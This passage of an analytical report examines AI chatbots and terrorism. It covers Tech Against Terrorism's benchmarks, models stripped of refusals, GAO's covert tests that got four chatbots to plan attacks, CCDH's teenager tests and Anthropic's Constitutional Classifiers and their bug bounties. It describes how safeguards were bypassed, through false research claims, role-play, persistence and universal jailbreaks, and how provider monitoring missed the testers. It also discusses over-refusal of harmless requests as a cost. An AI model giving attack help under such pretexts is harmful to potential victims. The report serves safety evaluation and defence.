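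All the prompts were in English, and the testers graded only the first reply to each. The 27 models together gave almost 2,500 replies. If every model got the same prompts, each answered only about 90, or roughly 30 requests in three versions.

Graders judged whether the model had complied and whether its answer provided uplift over the automated web searches described earlier. A model could therefore comply without providing uplift. For the most dangerous weapons, the group also considered whether the answer was accurate.

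In its summaries of the pilot, the group did not say whether people or another language model graded the replies, or how often two graders agreed. This matters because many replies are hard to classify, and in the study by Akinode and colleagues, native speakers often disagreed with the automated grading of Hausa replies. Graders should agree more easily on English replies, but it is harder to judge whether an answer would help an attacker than whether it is harmful.

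### What the models answered

The models fully refused 57 percent of the time. Another 15 percent of replies were hedged compliance, the largest category other than refusals. A tester who searched only for polite refusal phrases might have counted both groups and reported a refusal rate of 72 percent.

Of all replies, 43 percent were not full refusals. About a third of all replies gave usable uplift, so roughly one in ten was neither a full refusal nor much use to an attacker. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about weapons that went beyond what the web searches had found, and the group judged that nine of them had supplied accurate, practical instructions.

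Refusals depended heavily on the subject. Models usually refused the most recognisable requests about weapons, but they complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about operational security and about using AI agents to plan or act. Adam Hadley, who founded Tech Against Terrorism, concluded that developers had built safeguards around the questions they expected. If he is right, the safeguards miss much of what the Boko Haram defectors said they had used chatbots for.

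Results varied widely between providers. Tech Against Terrorism ranked Claude, from Anthropic, and Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, as the safest models, with MiniMax, from China, close behind. Two models from the French company Mistral came near the bottom, along with two abliterated models. The group concluded that open and closed models did not differ consistently. Falcon3's result shows that a model with published weights can refuse well as released, but the pilot included only four closed models, too few to establish much about closed models as a group.

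The "third of replies" average gives a little-known model the same weight as one that hundreds of millions of people use, so it does not estimate how often a real attacker gets help. Because 23 of the 27 models were open-weight, the pilot mainly tested the refusals that developers had trained into their models. It shows much less about the classifiers and account checks that surround a commercial chatbot.

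### What changing the stated purpose isolates

The models complied with 17 percent of requests when users said they wanted to cause harm, and with 42 percent when users made the same requests while claiming to be researchers. The technical content stayed the same, so the increase came from a claim the models had no way to check, rather than from the subject, language or difficulty of the questions. A lack of knowledge can't explain the extra refusals either, because a model that answered a supposed researcher could also have answered a supposed terrorist.

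Both averages appear to include the two abliterated models, which would comply whatever the user claimed. Without them, the rates would be about 11 and 38 percent, assuming that every model counts equally and that the stated purpose made no difference to those two. The rate for the remaining models would then have more than tripled, so the published figures may understate the proportional increase.

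However, the comparison combines two effects. Declaring a wish to kill people should make a model more likely than usual to refuse, and claiming to do research may make it less likely. A real attacker would hardly ever declare such a wish. Comparing the research version of each request with the neutral version, which states no purpose, could measure how much he gains by lying. The group's summaries of the pilot don't include a compliance rate for the neutral version. If it was close to 42 percent, an attacker would gain little by posing as a researcher and would only need to avoid announcing his plans.

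Hadley attributes the weakness to training models both to help legitimate researchers and to refuse malicious users, two aims that conflict when a user claims to be doing research. According to The National, he said that a model that refuses a user who claims to be a terrorist but answers one who claims to be a researcher "has been made polite". His group wants developers to test whether changing the stated purpose of a request changes the model's answer.

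A sentence typed by the user is very weak evidence of context, which undercuts the objection that the models were doing what their developers intended. OpenAI's guidance, for example, allows the same information to be appropriate in one context and not in another, but applying it requires some evidence of the context. Refusing the most dangerous requests from everyone would also do less harm here than in cybersecurity, because far fewer people have an honest need for a bomb recipe than for an analysis of malware.

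### Models with their refusals removed

The two abliterated models in the pilot, which third parties had made and distributed, complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. The testers compared these models with the standard versions, which isolates the effect of refusal training, just as comparing the three versions of each request isolates the effect of a stated purpose.

All 13 models in the October round failed. On average, they answered between 87 and 92 percent of questions about terrorist activity, according to a Czech report, ČT24's *Mnohým AI chybí dostatečná opatření při dotazech vztažených k terorismu, varuje zpráva* (2026). In the clearest comparison, Meta's original Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 for safety, while an altered copy scored about 3 and refused nothing, as reported in Yeni Şafak's *Most AI models fail terrorism safety tests*.

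These figures measure willingness to help, but a model that answers every question can still get many of them wrong. Hadley acknowledges that abliteration can make a model less capable, and the "8B" in Llama's name means it has 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Altering more capable models is more dangerous. Tech Against Terrorism reported that people took less than three days on average to strip the safeguards from a newly published model.

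Hadley uses this result to answer sceptics who say that terrorists prefer technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. He argues that an abliterated model on private hardware fits that description almost perfectly, and that no provider can watch its users or cut them off. He is right about monitoring. It is less clear that the models are easy to use, since Islamic State supporters on the chat server were asking each other for advice on "dark" models. The largest models also need far more computing power than an individual is likely to own. Hadley responds that somebody could run an altered model as an online service in a country with permissive laws.

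LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* describes a self-identified Nazi who used a model with its safeguards removed, gave it a persona and charged for access. The chatbot answered questions about weapons and praised a terrorist by name. According to Yeni Şafak, the October report contained no other evidence that extremists used the models it had tested.

Tech Against Terrorism values open-weight models for research, privacy and national independence, and doesn't want to ban them. It wants developers to try removing their own models' safeguards before release and to publish the results. It also wants companies that distribute altered copies to verify who downloads them. Hugging Face, a platform where people share models, hosted more than 29,000 collections of files advertised as uncensored in late September. The company replied that it regularly moderates content that breaks its rules, but said some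 of the recommendations could undermine open research. The objection has some merit, because an uncensored model can also serve novelists or people who study how refusals work, and the 29,000 figure doesn't measure how many of the models would help an attacker.

### The October round

In the second round, the group changed the models, the number of requests and how it reported its results, so a comparison with July can't show whether chatbots became safer in between.

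| | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 27, including 2 abliterated | 162, including 13 abliterated |
| Requests | About 30 per model, in three versions | 627 |
| Headline result | A third of replies gave usable uplift | Three in five ranked models failed |
| Success when claiming to be a terrorist | 17% | 1.9%, standard models only |
| Success when claiming to be a researcher | 42% | 16.9%, standard models only |

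The fall from 17 to 1.9 percent isn't clear evidence of progress, because the two rounds differed in what they measured. ČT24 reports that the October averages cover only standard models, whereas the July averages appear to include the two abliterated models. The October round also counted usable responses, which may be a stricter test than July's count of compliance with a request. The sample of standard models had also grown to 116. The effect of reframing appeared in both rounds despite these changes, so it probably doesn't depend on one choice of models or questions.

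Tech Against Terrorism ranked 134 of the 162 models. Of these, 81 failed, 51 gave some useful help without failing, and two passed provisionally. Both of those two came from Anthropic, according to LBC. The same results can therefore be summarized as "three in five failed" or "all but two helped", depending on how one judges the 51 that gave some help without failing.

The rule that one complete answer on a mass-casualty subject fails a model, which CBS News reported, is demanding for such a long test. If a model had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of giving such an answer to each request, the probability of at least one in 627 requests would be

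$$1 - 0.999^{627} \approx 0.47.$$

The real number of chances is smaller because only some of the requests concerned mass-casualty subjects, but the calculation shows how a model can refuse nearly every request and still fail. LBC reports that 41 models gave four or more answers that a terrorist could use without further information. If the testers applied the same standard to both counts, about half of the failing models gave three or fewer such answers.

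A good argument for the strict rule is that an attacker needs only one correct answer and can ask several models. But a model that made one mistake gets the same pass-or-fail label as one that answered everything, so the group's score out of 100 is more useful for telling them apart.

The 13 abliterated models don't account for the high failure rate. If all of them were among the ranked models, 68 of the other 121 also failed, or 56 percent. LBC also reports that 24 models gave a complete answer even when the user openly said he was a terrorist. At least 11 of those 24 were not abliterated, because the test included only 13 such models.

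Meta replied that its models undergo safety evaluations and that its policies prohibit harmful uses. That may be true of the original Llama, which scored 97, but a policy can't stop someone from misusing an altered copy that they run privately.

### How far to trust the scores

Hadley describes the July figures as lower bounds because the test gave attackers only one attempt. He is right that a persistent person would probably get more. In Marx and Dunaiski's study, models that refused nearly all single questions complied during longer conversations, and FedScoop reported that GAO's investigators got past the safeguards on all four platforms they tested, including Claude. Anthropic's two passes in October are therefore useful evidence that the models refuse single questions well, but they don't show how the models respond to repeated attempts.

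However, the lower bound applies only to persistence. The share of replies with usable uplift could be too high if graders were too generous in deciding what would help an attacker. It could also be too high if the automated web searches ended earlier than a determined person's would, because they would find less and the model's answer would then seem to add more than it did.

*Red-Teaming the Risks of Using AI in Biological Attacks*, by the American research organisation RAND, describes an experiment in which several dozen researchers worked in small teams for seven weeks to plan an imaginary attack. Some teams had language models, and others had only the internet. Experts who graded the plans found no significant difference between the two groups. The best plan came from a team skilled in using language models, but according to its chat logs, the plan relied on academic papers rather than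 the model.

A grader looking only at the finished plan could have wrongly credited the model. RAND's design avoids this by measuring what people achieve with and without the tool. But it is slow and expensive, and the models may be out of date by the time the results appear, as the ones RAND tested now are. Tech Against Terrorism's method can cover more than a hundred models within weeks of their release, but it can only estimate how much an answer would help. Entrevue's *Terrorism* (2026) notes that the October tests measured the information models provided, not a person's ability to use it.

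The benchmark also tests models only in English, so a high score may not hold in other languages. The unaltered Llama 3.1 8B did very well in October, but Azime and colleagues had found it much less safe in African languages than in English. The benchmark's developers plan to add other languages and longer conversations to later versions.

Every request in the pilot was harmful, so it did not measure how often models refuse harmless requests. A chatbot that refused every message would get a perfect score but be useless. A developer that trained its models to rise in Tech Against Terrorism's ranking could make them refuse more harmless requests, as Lemofouet and colleagues' Hausa training did, and the ranking would not show it. Adding harmless requests on similar subjects, such as a history student's question about a past attack, would show which models refuse the harmful requests but answer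 the harmless ones.

### Why the incident tracker doesn't show that AI caused the attacks

Tech Against Terrorism also tracks real incidents, and by July 2026 it had recorded more than 30 public cases of terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence in which AI had served as what the group calls an "operational assistant". The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths.

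The tracker is good evidence that some attackers use chatbots, which no benchmark can show. But its death total covers everyone killed in the listed attacks, without separating what the chatbot contributed from what the attacker would have done anyway. If a man who has already bought a gun asks a chatbot for a building's opening hours and then kills five people there, the chatbot has assisted him, but he could have found the hours on the building's website.

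*AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) gives the example of the deadly explosion at the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025. Tech Against Terrorism found that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the explosion. ChatGPT could therefore have contributed, but to establish that it did, an investigator would have to know what it replied, whether the reply was correct, and whether the bomb-maker followed it or already knew how to proceed.

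In an earlier analysis, GNET had only three public cases to consider and found none in which generative AI had provided a capability that would have been difficult to get by other means. It was unclear whether at least two of the three were terrorism. The longer list may include stronger examples, but its length alone doesn't show that AI provided such a capability.

The tracker can't show whether chatbots make attacks more common or more deadly either, because it includes only cases that involved AI. Showing that would require comparing those cases with similar plots in which nobody used a chatbot, including failed ones. The count could also be too low. Hadley points out that arrests and prosecutions reflect conduct from months or years earlier and miss anyone who was never charged. A plotter who used an abliterated model on his own computer would leave no record with a provider, so the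 police might learn about it only if they seized the machine.

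## Testers who posed as attackers

Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark grades only a model's first reply, but an attacker who gets a refusal can try again. In spring 2026, GAO investigators posed as ordinary users and kept questioning Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok until each had given them information that could help with an attack. They then asked experts whether the information was correct. A few months earlier, testers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, had posed as teenagers and made little effort to hide their interest in violence. Most of the chatbots they tested helped them anyway.

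### How GAO designed its test

GAO usually reviews the work of government agencies, but in this case it secretly tested commercial products. Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, had asked it to describe how people could use commercial AI to threaten national security and cause economic harm. GAO worked on the project from December 2025 to October 2026. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is dated 16 October, and GAO released it to the public on 18 November.

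The investigators used survey and web-traffic data to identify the four most used platforms as of April 2026. After talking to experts, they chose two scenarios: a bombing that would kill or injure many people, and damage to the electrical grid that would hurt the economy. They randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario so they could not match a platform with the scenario they thought it would handle worst.

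According to Homeland Security Newswire, the testers used Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. These were the models available to ordinary customers that spring. The four companies learned of the test only afterwards, when GAO interviewed their officials. GAO printed the companies' written responses in its report.

GAO calls the platforms A, B, C and D in its results and doesn't reveal which company's chatbot produced which plan. It also withheld its prompts and the details of how it got past the safeguards. Kevin Walsh, the GAO official who presented the tests, said there had been "rigorous internal debate" about whether to publish at all, according to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026). Leaving out the prompts makes the test harder for attackers to copy, but it also prevents other researchers from repeating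 it. Because the results don't name the chatbots, customers can't find out which one gave the most dangerous answers.

### What happened after the refusals

The investigators met some resistance on every platform and overcame it each time. Both chatbots in the bombing scenario refused at first but "eventually generated the requested information", according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. In the grid scenario, one chatbot refused to explain how to get the necessary materials but later did.

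The investigators used techniques that GAO describes as common, such as role-play and false purposes. They got usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours of testing, though GAO cautions that the time could vary with the subject and the user's experience.

The chatbots often refused, but the investigators easily got around the refusals and obtained what they were after. Walsh said that GAO had discussed more than 300 of its prompts with one of the companies, whose representatives sorted the replies roughly equally into harmless answers, refusals, and attempts to steer the user towards something safer. "That's almost showing off their safeguards, right?" he said, as FedScoop reported.

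Walsh didn't name the company, but it may have been OpenAI, which said it had reviewed 325 responses and found three that fell short of its policies. By that count, the failure rate was less than 1 percent, and a benchmark that averaged over all the responses would give ChatGPT an excellent score. GAO nevertheless concluded that ChatGPT had provided information someone could use in an attack.

A short test could easily miss such a low failure rate. If a chatbot gave a forbidden answer to 3 in every 325 requests, the probability that a test of 30 unrelated requests would find no failures is

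$$\left(1 - \frac{3}{325}\right)^{30} \approx 0.76.$$

About three such tests in four would therefore find nothing wrong. The calculation treats requests as independent, but a persistent tester can learn from each refusal and build on each useful answer. OpenAI's count could also understate what the investigators learned, because some replies that complied with OpenAI's rules may have helped them when combined with others.

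### How GAO checked the answers

GAO worked with experts to decide which parts of the plans it could check safely. The investigators then did their own research, visited and watched sites, and interviewed specialists. They showed the instructions for one explosive device to a bomb squad commander, who confirmed that it would detonate, Walsh told Cybernews. Other experts told GAO that the attacks on the grid would have had an effect.

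Such checks are much stronger evidence than a grader's opinion of whether a reply looks useful. A bomb squad commander can spot a mistake that would make a device fail, but a language model grading the reply might miss it because the text sounds confident.

According to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026), the investigators also found that one chatbot had put roads in the wrong place and that another had failed to account for high walls. These mistakes could have ruined the plans of someone who trusted the answers, but an attacker who visited the site, as the investigators did, would probably have noticed them.

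Walsh told Cybernews that the answers in the grid scenario had some problems but that the two chatbots in the bombing scenario were "free of hallucinations". That can't be true of everything they wrote, because one plan proposed a date on which no event was scheduled, and according to GAO's results, only the chatbots in the bombing scenario gave exact dates. Walsh may have meant only the technical instructions.

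GAO concluded that the plans were largely viable, not that the attacks would have succeeded. It had also changed some of its checks for safety reasons. The experts judged the plans only on paper, and an inexperienced person might fail to carry out correct instructions. Walsh himself pointed out that a chatbot can't go to the store for its user.

### The companies' objections

Anthropic accepted GAO's basic finding, conceding in its letter to the agency that someone persistent enough can get harmful material from a chatbot by lying about why they want it, CBS News reported. It said it couldn't verify GAO's results and asked for more detail so that it could reproduce them and improve its safeguards. The companies also questioned how much the test proved.

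| Objection | Raised by | GAO's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Too few trials for statistical significance or for comparing platforms | Anthropic | GAO agreed |
| No comparison with what a user could find without a chatbot | Anthropic | A controlled comparison would be useful, but measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of the work |
| Unclear which details came from the chatbot | OpenAI | The methodology has more information, and ChatGPT did ultimately give usable help |
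| The models have since improved | All four companies | Providers will keep refining safeguards, but the technology in its current state can be dangerous |

Anthropic was right about the number of trials. Each platform faced one scenario, so if one chatbot gave more help than another, the reason could have been the scenario, the investigators' luck or a real difference in safeguards. The test is therefore not a sound basis for ranking the four companies.

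But four successes in four attempts are still some evidence against a low chance of success. If a team like GAO's had a 47 percent chance against each platform and the results were independent, it would succeed against all four only about 5 percent of the time, since $0.47^4 \approx 0.05$. A much lower chance would therefore be hard to reconcile with the results. The estimate is rough, because the same people ran all four tests and probably got better at it. A single success is enough to show that it is possible to bypass a platform's safeguards.

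The lack of a comparison with web search is a more serious weakness, because GAO's main claim about danger depends on that comparison. GAO accepts that many of the specifics were already online, but CBS News reported that it also claims the chatbots could suggest ideas or methods "that would not have been readily surfaced by basic research". To support this, GAO would have needed to give a second group of investigators the same scenarios and only a search engine, as in RAND's experiment on biological attacks.

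OpenAI complained that GAO had not consistently separated ChatGPT's contributions from information from the investigators, outside research or GAO's own analysis. GAO replied that it had set out to examine how someone could use commercial AI maliciously, according to IBTimes UK. That reply is reasonable up to a point, because a real attacker would also bring his own knowledge and look things up elsewhere, and a chatbot that fills only the gaps in a plan may still be what makes the plan work.

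However, the objection matters a great deal for another of GAO's claims, that generative AI gives less skilled people expertise they lack. GAO's testers were professional investigators who could consult experts, and MeriTalk reports that they drew on their own experience to put the plans together. They may have known which answers to trust and what to ask next, as the specialists in Boko Haram's AI units probably could. We therefore can't infer from the test how a novice would have done. GAO could find out by giving the same task to volunteers with no relevant training, although it would have to supervise them closely and keep the results secret.

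Google said that GAO had tested earlier models, and the other companies also described improvements since the spring. SpaceXAI made the broadest claim, saying it had configured Grok to refuse requests with criminal intent "even when that intent is hidden", Scripps News reported. But a request that hides its intent well enough looks the same as an honest one, so Grok can't refuse all such requests without also refusing some honest users.

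About half a year passed between GAO's tests and the release of its report, and the companies replaced or updated their models in that time. GAO's results therefore may not describe the chatbots available in November. Any careful test of this kind will have the same problem, because checking the answers and reviewing the companies' comments takes months. Only another test could show whether the newer versions would have withstood the same investigators.

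### OpenAI's replay on a newer model

OpenAI also gave a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, the requests behind the 325 responses it had reviewed. The company said that the new model generally refused more often or offered safer alternatives, and that it refused the requests behind the three responses that had broken OpenAI's policies. Nobody outside the company verified these results.

Even if OpenAI reported the results accurately, a replay is a much easier test than the original. GAO's investigators chose each message after seeing how the older model had answered the previous one. If GPT-6 Astra had refused, they would have changed their approach, but a replay continues with the next message regardless. In the study by Marx and Dunaiski, harmful answers became more common when people replaced fixed scripts, so GPT-6 Astra would probably do worse against a live tester than it did in the replay.

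More refusals aren't always an improvement. If OpenAI was the company Walsh described, about a third of the original replies were harmless answers, and a model that also refused to give them would be less useful and no safer. To show progress, OpenAI would need to report GPT-6 Astra's results on harmful and harmless requests separately.

If OpenAI's account is correct, the replay shows that the new model no longer gives those three answers to those messages. This is worth checking after any test, since a provider that can't fix a failure it has seen is unlikely to fix others. An independent team could make the check more convincing by starting new conversations with the same goals.

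### What the providers noticed

GAO's test also covered whether a provider notices a suspicious customer, which a benchmark of single questions doesn't measure. The investigators spent hours asking about attacks and kept trying after refusals. A good monitoring system should detect this behavior more easily than a single cleverly worded message.

The results were poor. The only suspension came after the testing had ended. Two other companies removed information from chat histories, but may have done so in error. According to Scripps News, those two were in the grid scenario, so the company that suspended the account must have been one of the two in the bombing scenario. There is no report that the fourth company did anything beyond refusing requests.

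Deleting an answer from a chat history does little once the user has read it. GAO's investigators already had the information, and a real attacker could have copied it. Deletion may still keep the answer from someone else who later gets into the account.

A late suspension can still be useful because an attacker who has finished planning usually has to gather materials and travel, which gives the provider some time to warn the police. But closing the account without telling anyone may only prompt him to open another. GAO's summary of the platforms' responses lists refusals, removed information and suspended accounts, but no warnings to the police.

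Speed also makes monitoring harder. Providers can examine an account's behaviour over weeks, which may help against groups that keep asking questions, such as Boko Haram's AI units. GAO's investigators, however, needed less than 12 hours per platform. A system that reviews accounts once a day might not detect such an exchange until it was over, even if it recognised the pattern on its first review.

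SpaceXAI said it treats paid accounts in the United States as lower-risk, which suggests a related weakness. The Islamic State trainers had given Boko Haram's commanders paid subscriptions and software that can hide a user's location. An attacker with a little money could use both to get the lighter moderation that SpaceXAI intended for its more trustworthy customers.

The companies didn't know about the test, so their responses are better evidence of how monitoring works in practice than a demonstration arranged with the provider would be. But there are only four cases, and GAO's accounts may have lacked some of the signs that would alert a provider to a real attacker, such as a connection to a known extremist or to an account it had banned.

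### Testers who posed as teenagers

CCDH and the broadcaster CNN tested ten chatbots in late 2025, and CCDH published the results as *Killer Apps* (2026). The testers posed as teenagers in 18 scenarios, half set in the United States and half in Ireland. They asked questions that showed a growing interest in violence and then asked for practical help, without using jailbreaks. The refused question about where to buy knives came from this test.

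Eight of the ten chatbots regularly helped the testers posing as teenagers. Perplexity, an AI search service, helped in all of its responses, and Meta AI in 97 percent. The other two usually refused, Claude in 68 percent of its responses and My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, in 54 percent. Overall, the chatbots helped about three-quarters of the time and discouraged violence in only 12 percent of cases.

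The companies raised some of the same objections GAO later heard. Google said CCDH had tested an older model. OpenAI called the methods flawed and misleading and said it had since strengthened ChatGPT's safeguards. Meta said it had taken steps to fix the problem.

Some of the help was information anyone can look up, such as a school's map, so the percentages are a poor measure of how much more dangerous a chatbot would make a violent teenager. But the test also checked whether a chatbot would detect that something was wrong. A shop assistant who had just heard a boy talk about revenge on his classmates should hesitate to sell him a knife, even if he could buy one elsewhere.

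CCDH's testers left their intentions visible, so a chatbot could have done well by taking their earlier messages seriously. GAO's investigators misrepresented their purpose, which made their earlier messages misleading. A chatbot that pays close attention to context should therefore do better in CCDH's test but may be easier to deceive in GAO's, because it could rely on a convincing false story.

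Claude refused more often than any other chatbot in CCDH's test, yet GAO's investigators got past its safeguards within hours. The two tests used different models and questions, so the results don't measure a change in Claude. But they do suggest that a chatbot that usually refuses people who reveal their intentions may still help people who hide them.

Both kinds of failure matter because would-be attackers differ. An impulsive teenager may type exactly what he is thinking and stop at the first refusal, so even a simple safeguard could help. Someone with training, time and a prepared cover story is more like GAO's investigators. The Boko Haram defectors described people like this, though with far more outside support than GAO's team would have needed.

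### What persistence adds to a test

A persistent tester can find out what happens after a refusal, which a single prompt can't show. The tester can give a different reason for the request, return to an earlier answer, or ask the chatbot to fix a problem in its own advice. The tester can also check whether partial answers add up to a plan. GAO's result is about such a plan, whereas a benchmark usually grades each answer separately.

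Testing a chatbot through hours of conversation makes the results more realistic but harder to interpret. Other researchers can repeat a fixed question and compare models, whereas the outcome of a long conversation depends partly on the tester's skill and patience. Two equally safe chatbots could get different results because one tester found a better approach or gave up sooner.

Persistent testing also takes much more work. GAO tested four platforms once each in a project that lasted about ten months, while Tech Against Terrorism put 627 requests to more than 100 models. Testers could imitate persistent attackers more closely by setting a fixed time limit, using several people for each chatbot, and recording how long each person takes to get a usable answer. They could then report, for example, that half the testers had succeeded within three hours. A provider could use that figure to tell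 whether a new safeguard had slowed misuse, even if it hadn't prevented it.

Testers also choose whether to tell the provider about a test. A provider that knows can share information with the testers and correct mistakes sooner, but the test can't show whether its staff would have noticed the testers on their own. A sensible programme could begin covertly and give the provider the full transcripts afterwards. GAO did part of this by discussing its prompts with at least one company, but Anthropic was still asking for enough detail to reproduce the results in its October response.

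### The planned Senate hearing

GAO made no recommendations because it was reviewing private companies' products rather than a government agency. Hassan will lead the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee when the new Congress begins in January 2027. She said one of its first hearings would examine AI's risks to homeland security and critical infrastructure.

According to MeriTalk, she described an attack planned with AI's help as "a question of when – not if" unless Congress acts. GAO's test can't support a prediction that strong. It showed that skilled investigators could get usable plans, but it didn't measure how many people want such plans, or how many of those people would attack and succeed.

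Hassan has called for stronger safeguards before companies release their models, regular updates, and reports to the police when companies find illegal activity. She is also considering mandatory safety tests before release. Their value would depend on what they require. A test that only checked for refusals could have passed all four chatbots, because each refused at least some of GAO's requests or took other protective steps. A test that gave skilled people several hours with each model would have been more likely to find the failures, but it would cost more and would still miss problems in account monitoring, which a provider can only demonstrate once it has customers.

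A duty to report illegal activity would address that later stage, but a company can only report what it detects. Congress would also have to decide how certain a company must be before it gives a customer's name to the police. Novelists and researchers could come under investigation if the threshold is too low, but the police might hear about a plot too late to stop it if the threshold is too high.

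## Classifiers built to stop universal jailbreaks

GAO's investigators needed only a few bad answers, but someone trying to make a chemical or biological weapon would need much more help. Anthropic expects such a person to ask dozens of questions over weeks or months, according to its report on the stricter safeguards it applies to its more capable models. Getting past each refusal separately would be slow, so the most useful tool for an attacker is a universal jailbreak, one method that works on most harmful requests. Anthropic designed its Constitutional Classifiers mainly to stop these jailbreaks, and has paid outsiders to attack the classifiers.

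Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, the paper that introduced the system, argue that a novice needs reliable answers because he can't check them, needs them for almost every step, and needs them in detail. They illustrate this with a simple model of a project made up of several steps, in which the attacker has a 60 percent chance of a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets a partial one. For a project with ten steps, the probability of getting a detailed answer to all of them is

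$$0.6^{10} \approx 0.006.$$

Real steps aren't independent or equally hard, and a trained person might manage with partial answers. But the model shows why blocking even 40 percent of the detailed answers could ruin a novice's project.

### How the classifiers learn what to block

The developers start with a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language that describes allowed and forbidden content. The rules allow recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. The allowed categories matter as much as the forbidden ones, because a classifier that learned only what to block would probably block anything that sounded like chemistry.

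A language model that hasn't been trained to refuse requests then uses the rules to write thousands of requests and both harmless and harmful replies. Other programs paraphrase these examples, translate them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. The developers also add harmless requests from contractors. When a new threat appears, they can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks. The translations should narrow the language gap that Azime and colleagues found in published classifiers.

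The first version used two classifiers trained on these examples. One checked the user's input, and the other checked Claude's reply as it was produced, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After $k$ tokens, the output classifier estimated the probability $p_k$ that the complete reply would be harmful. If $p_k$ rose above a threshold, the system stopped the reply, so the user got only the beginning.

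The system can't undo a stop, so a single false alarm ruins a harmless reply. The developers therefore changed the training target gradually from each separate estimate to the highest one so far,

$$m_k = \max_{j \le k} p_j.$$

This teaches the classifier to keep its estimate low until it has good evidence of harm.

### The first version under attack

Anthropic tested a prototype through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to report flaws. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a single method that got answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent about 4,700 hours on it, though the figure could be between 3,200 and 7,400.

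A language model graded the answers by comparing them with those of a model that had no safeguards. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half as much detail as the unprotected model. Nine reports answered more than six questions in that much detail, and would count as universal jailbreaks if a jailbreak only had to work on most requests. Sharma and colleagues believe that the best reports mainly exploited the grading, for instance with very long answers that scored points without being very useful. That seems plausible, because no report matched the unprotected model's level of detail on more than five questions.

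The tradeoff for this robustness was that the prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. No provider could sell a chatbot that refused so often, so the bounty showed that classifiers could resist determined attackers, but not that they could do so in a usable product.

The developers then built a version that needed less computing power and covered only chemical weapons, and tested it automatically on about 10,000 generated jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a shorter account of the work, reports that the classifiers cut the success rate from 86 to 4.4 percent. The test included only attacks that had worked on a model without refusal training, so 86 percent is not the success rate of a typical attempt. On a sample of the bounty participants' prompts, Claude let through about 14 percent with its training alone and 0.5 percent with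 the prototype's two classifiers added.

In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the cheaper version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. It refused noticeably more questions about chemistry. It also raised computing costs by 23.7 percent, a large expense for a company that answers millions of questions.

In February 2025 Anthropic gave the public a week to try to make a protected version of Claude answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges. Nobody succeeded on all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

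Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally investigate users who kept triggering them and fix the weaknesses those users found. But real attackers have no one-week deadline. All four successes came at the end, so a longer challenge would probably have produced more.

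### The 2026 successor

The first version judged the user's messages and Claude's replies separately, so an attack could succeed if neither looked harmful on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic fixed this by having one classifier read each reply together with the conversation that led to it. This worked better but took about 50 percent more compute than the earlier pair of classifiers.

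To save money, the team added a cheap first check that passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at this stage because an alarm triggers a second check rather than a refusal.

In the final system, the first check is a probe, a simple formula that computes a weighted sum of Claude's activations. Claude has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost nothing to the cost. Cunningham and colleagues give an example based on published models, in which a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token and a small separate classifier about 8 billion. The probe sends roughly 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage, which combines the two scores:

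$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

Combining them helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. An attack that fools one may not fool the other.

The team paid people to attack each design. They counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the protected model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

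| Design | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output checks | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a combined check (final) | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

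The clearest improvement is in how much extra computing the system needs. Anthropic puts this at about 1 percent for the final system, compared with 23.7 percent for the first version.

The improvement in refusals is smaller than the 87 percent drop Anthropic reports. That figure compares the new rate of 0.05 percent, or one query in 2,000, with the 0.38 percent Anthropic reported in 2025. When Cunningham and colleagues measured the older design again, it refused 0.073 percent of queries, which would make the drop about a third.

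The attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and no method got the system to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes this as the first time attackers had found no universal jailbreak against Anthropic's approach. They also found none during the 2025 prototype's bounty, but that prototype refused almost half of its ordinary traffic.

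Whether the count is zero depends on the definition. Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the target questions, but their headline result counts only those that work on all eight. The vulnerability they found must have yielded answers to at least six, so it arguably meets their own definition.

A single discovery is also too few to show how much safer the final system is. At the oldest design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 discoveries on average. If discoveries were independent, the probability of seeing no more than one would be

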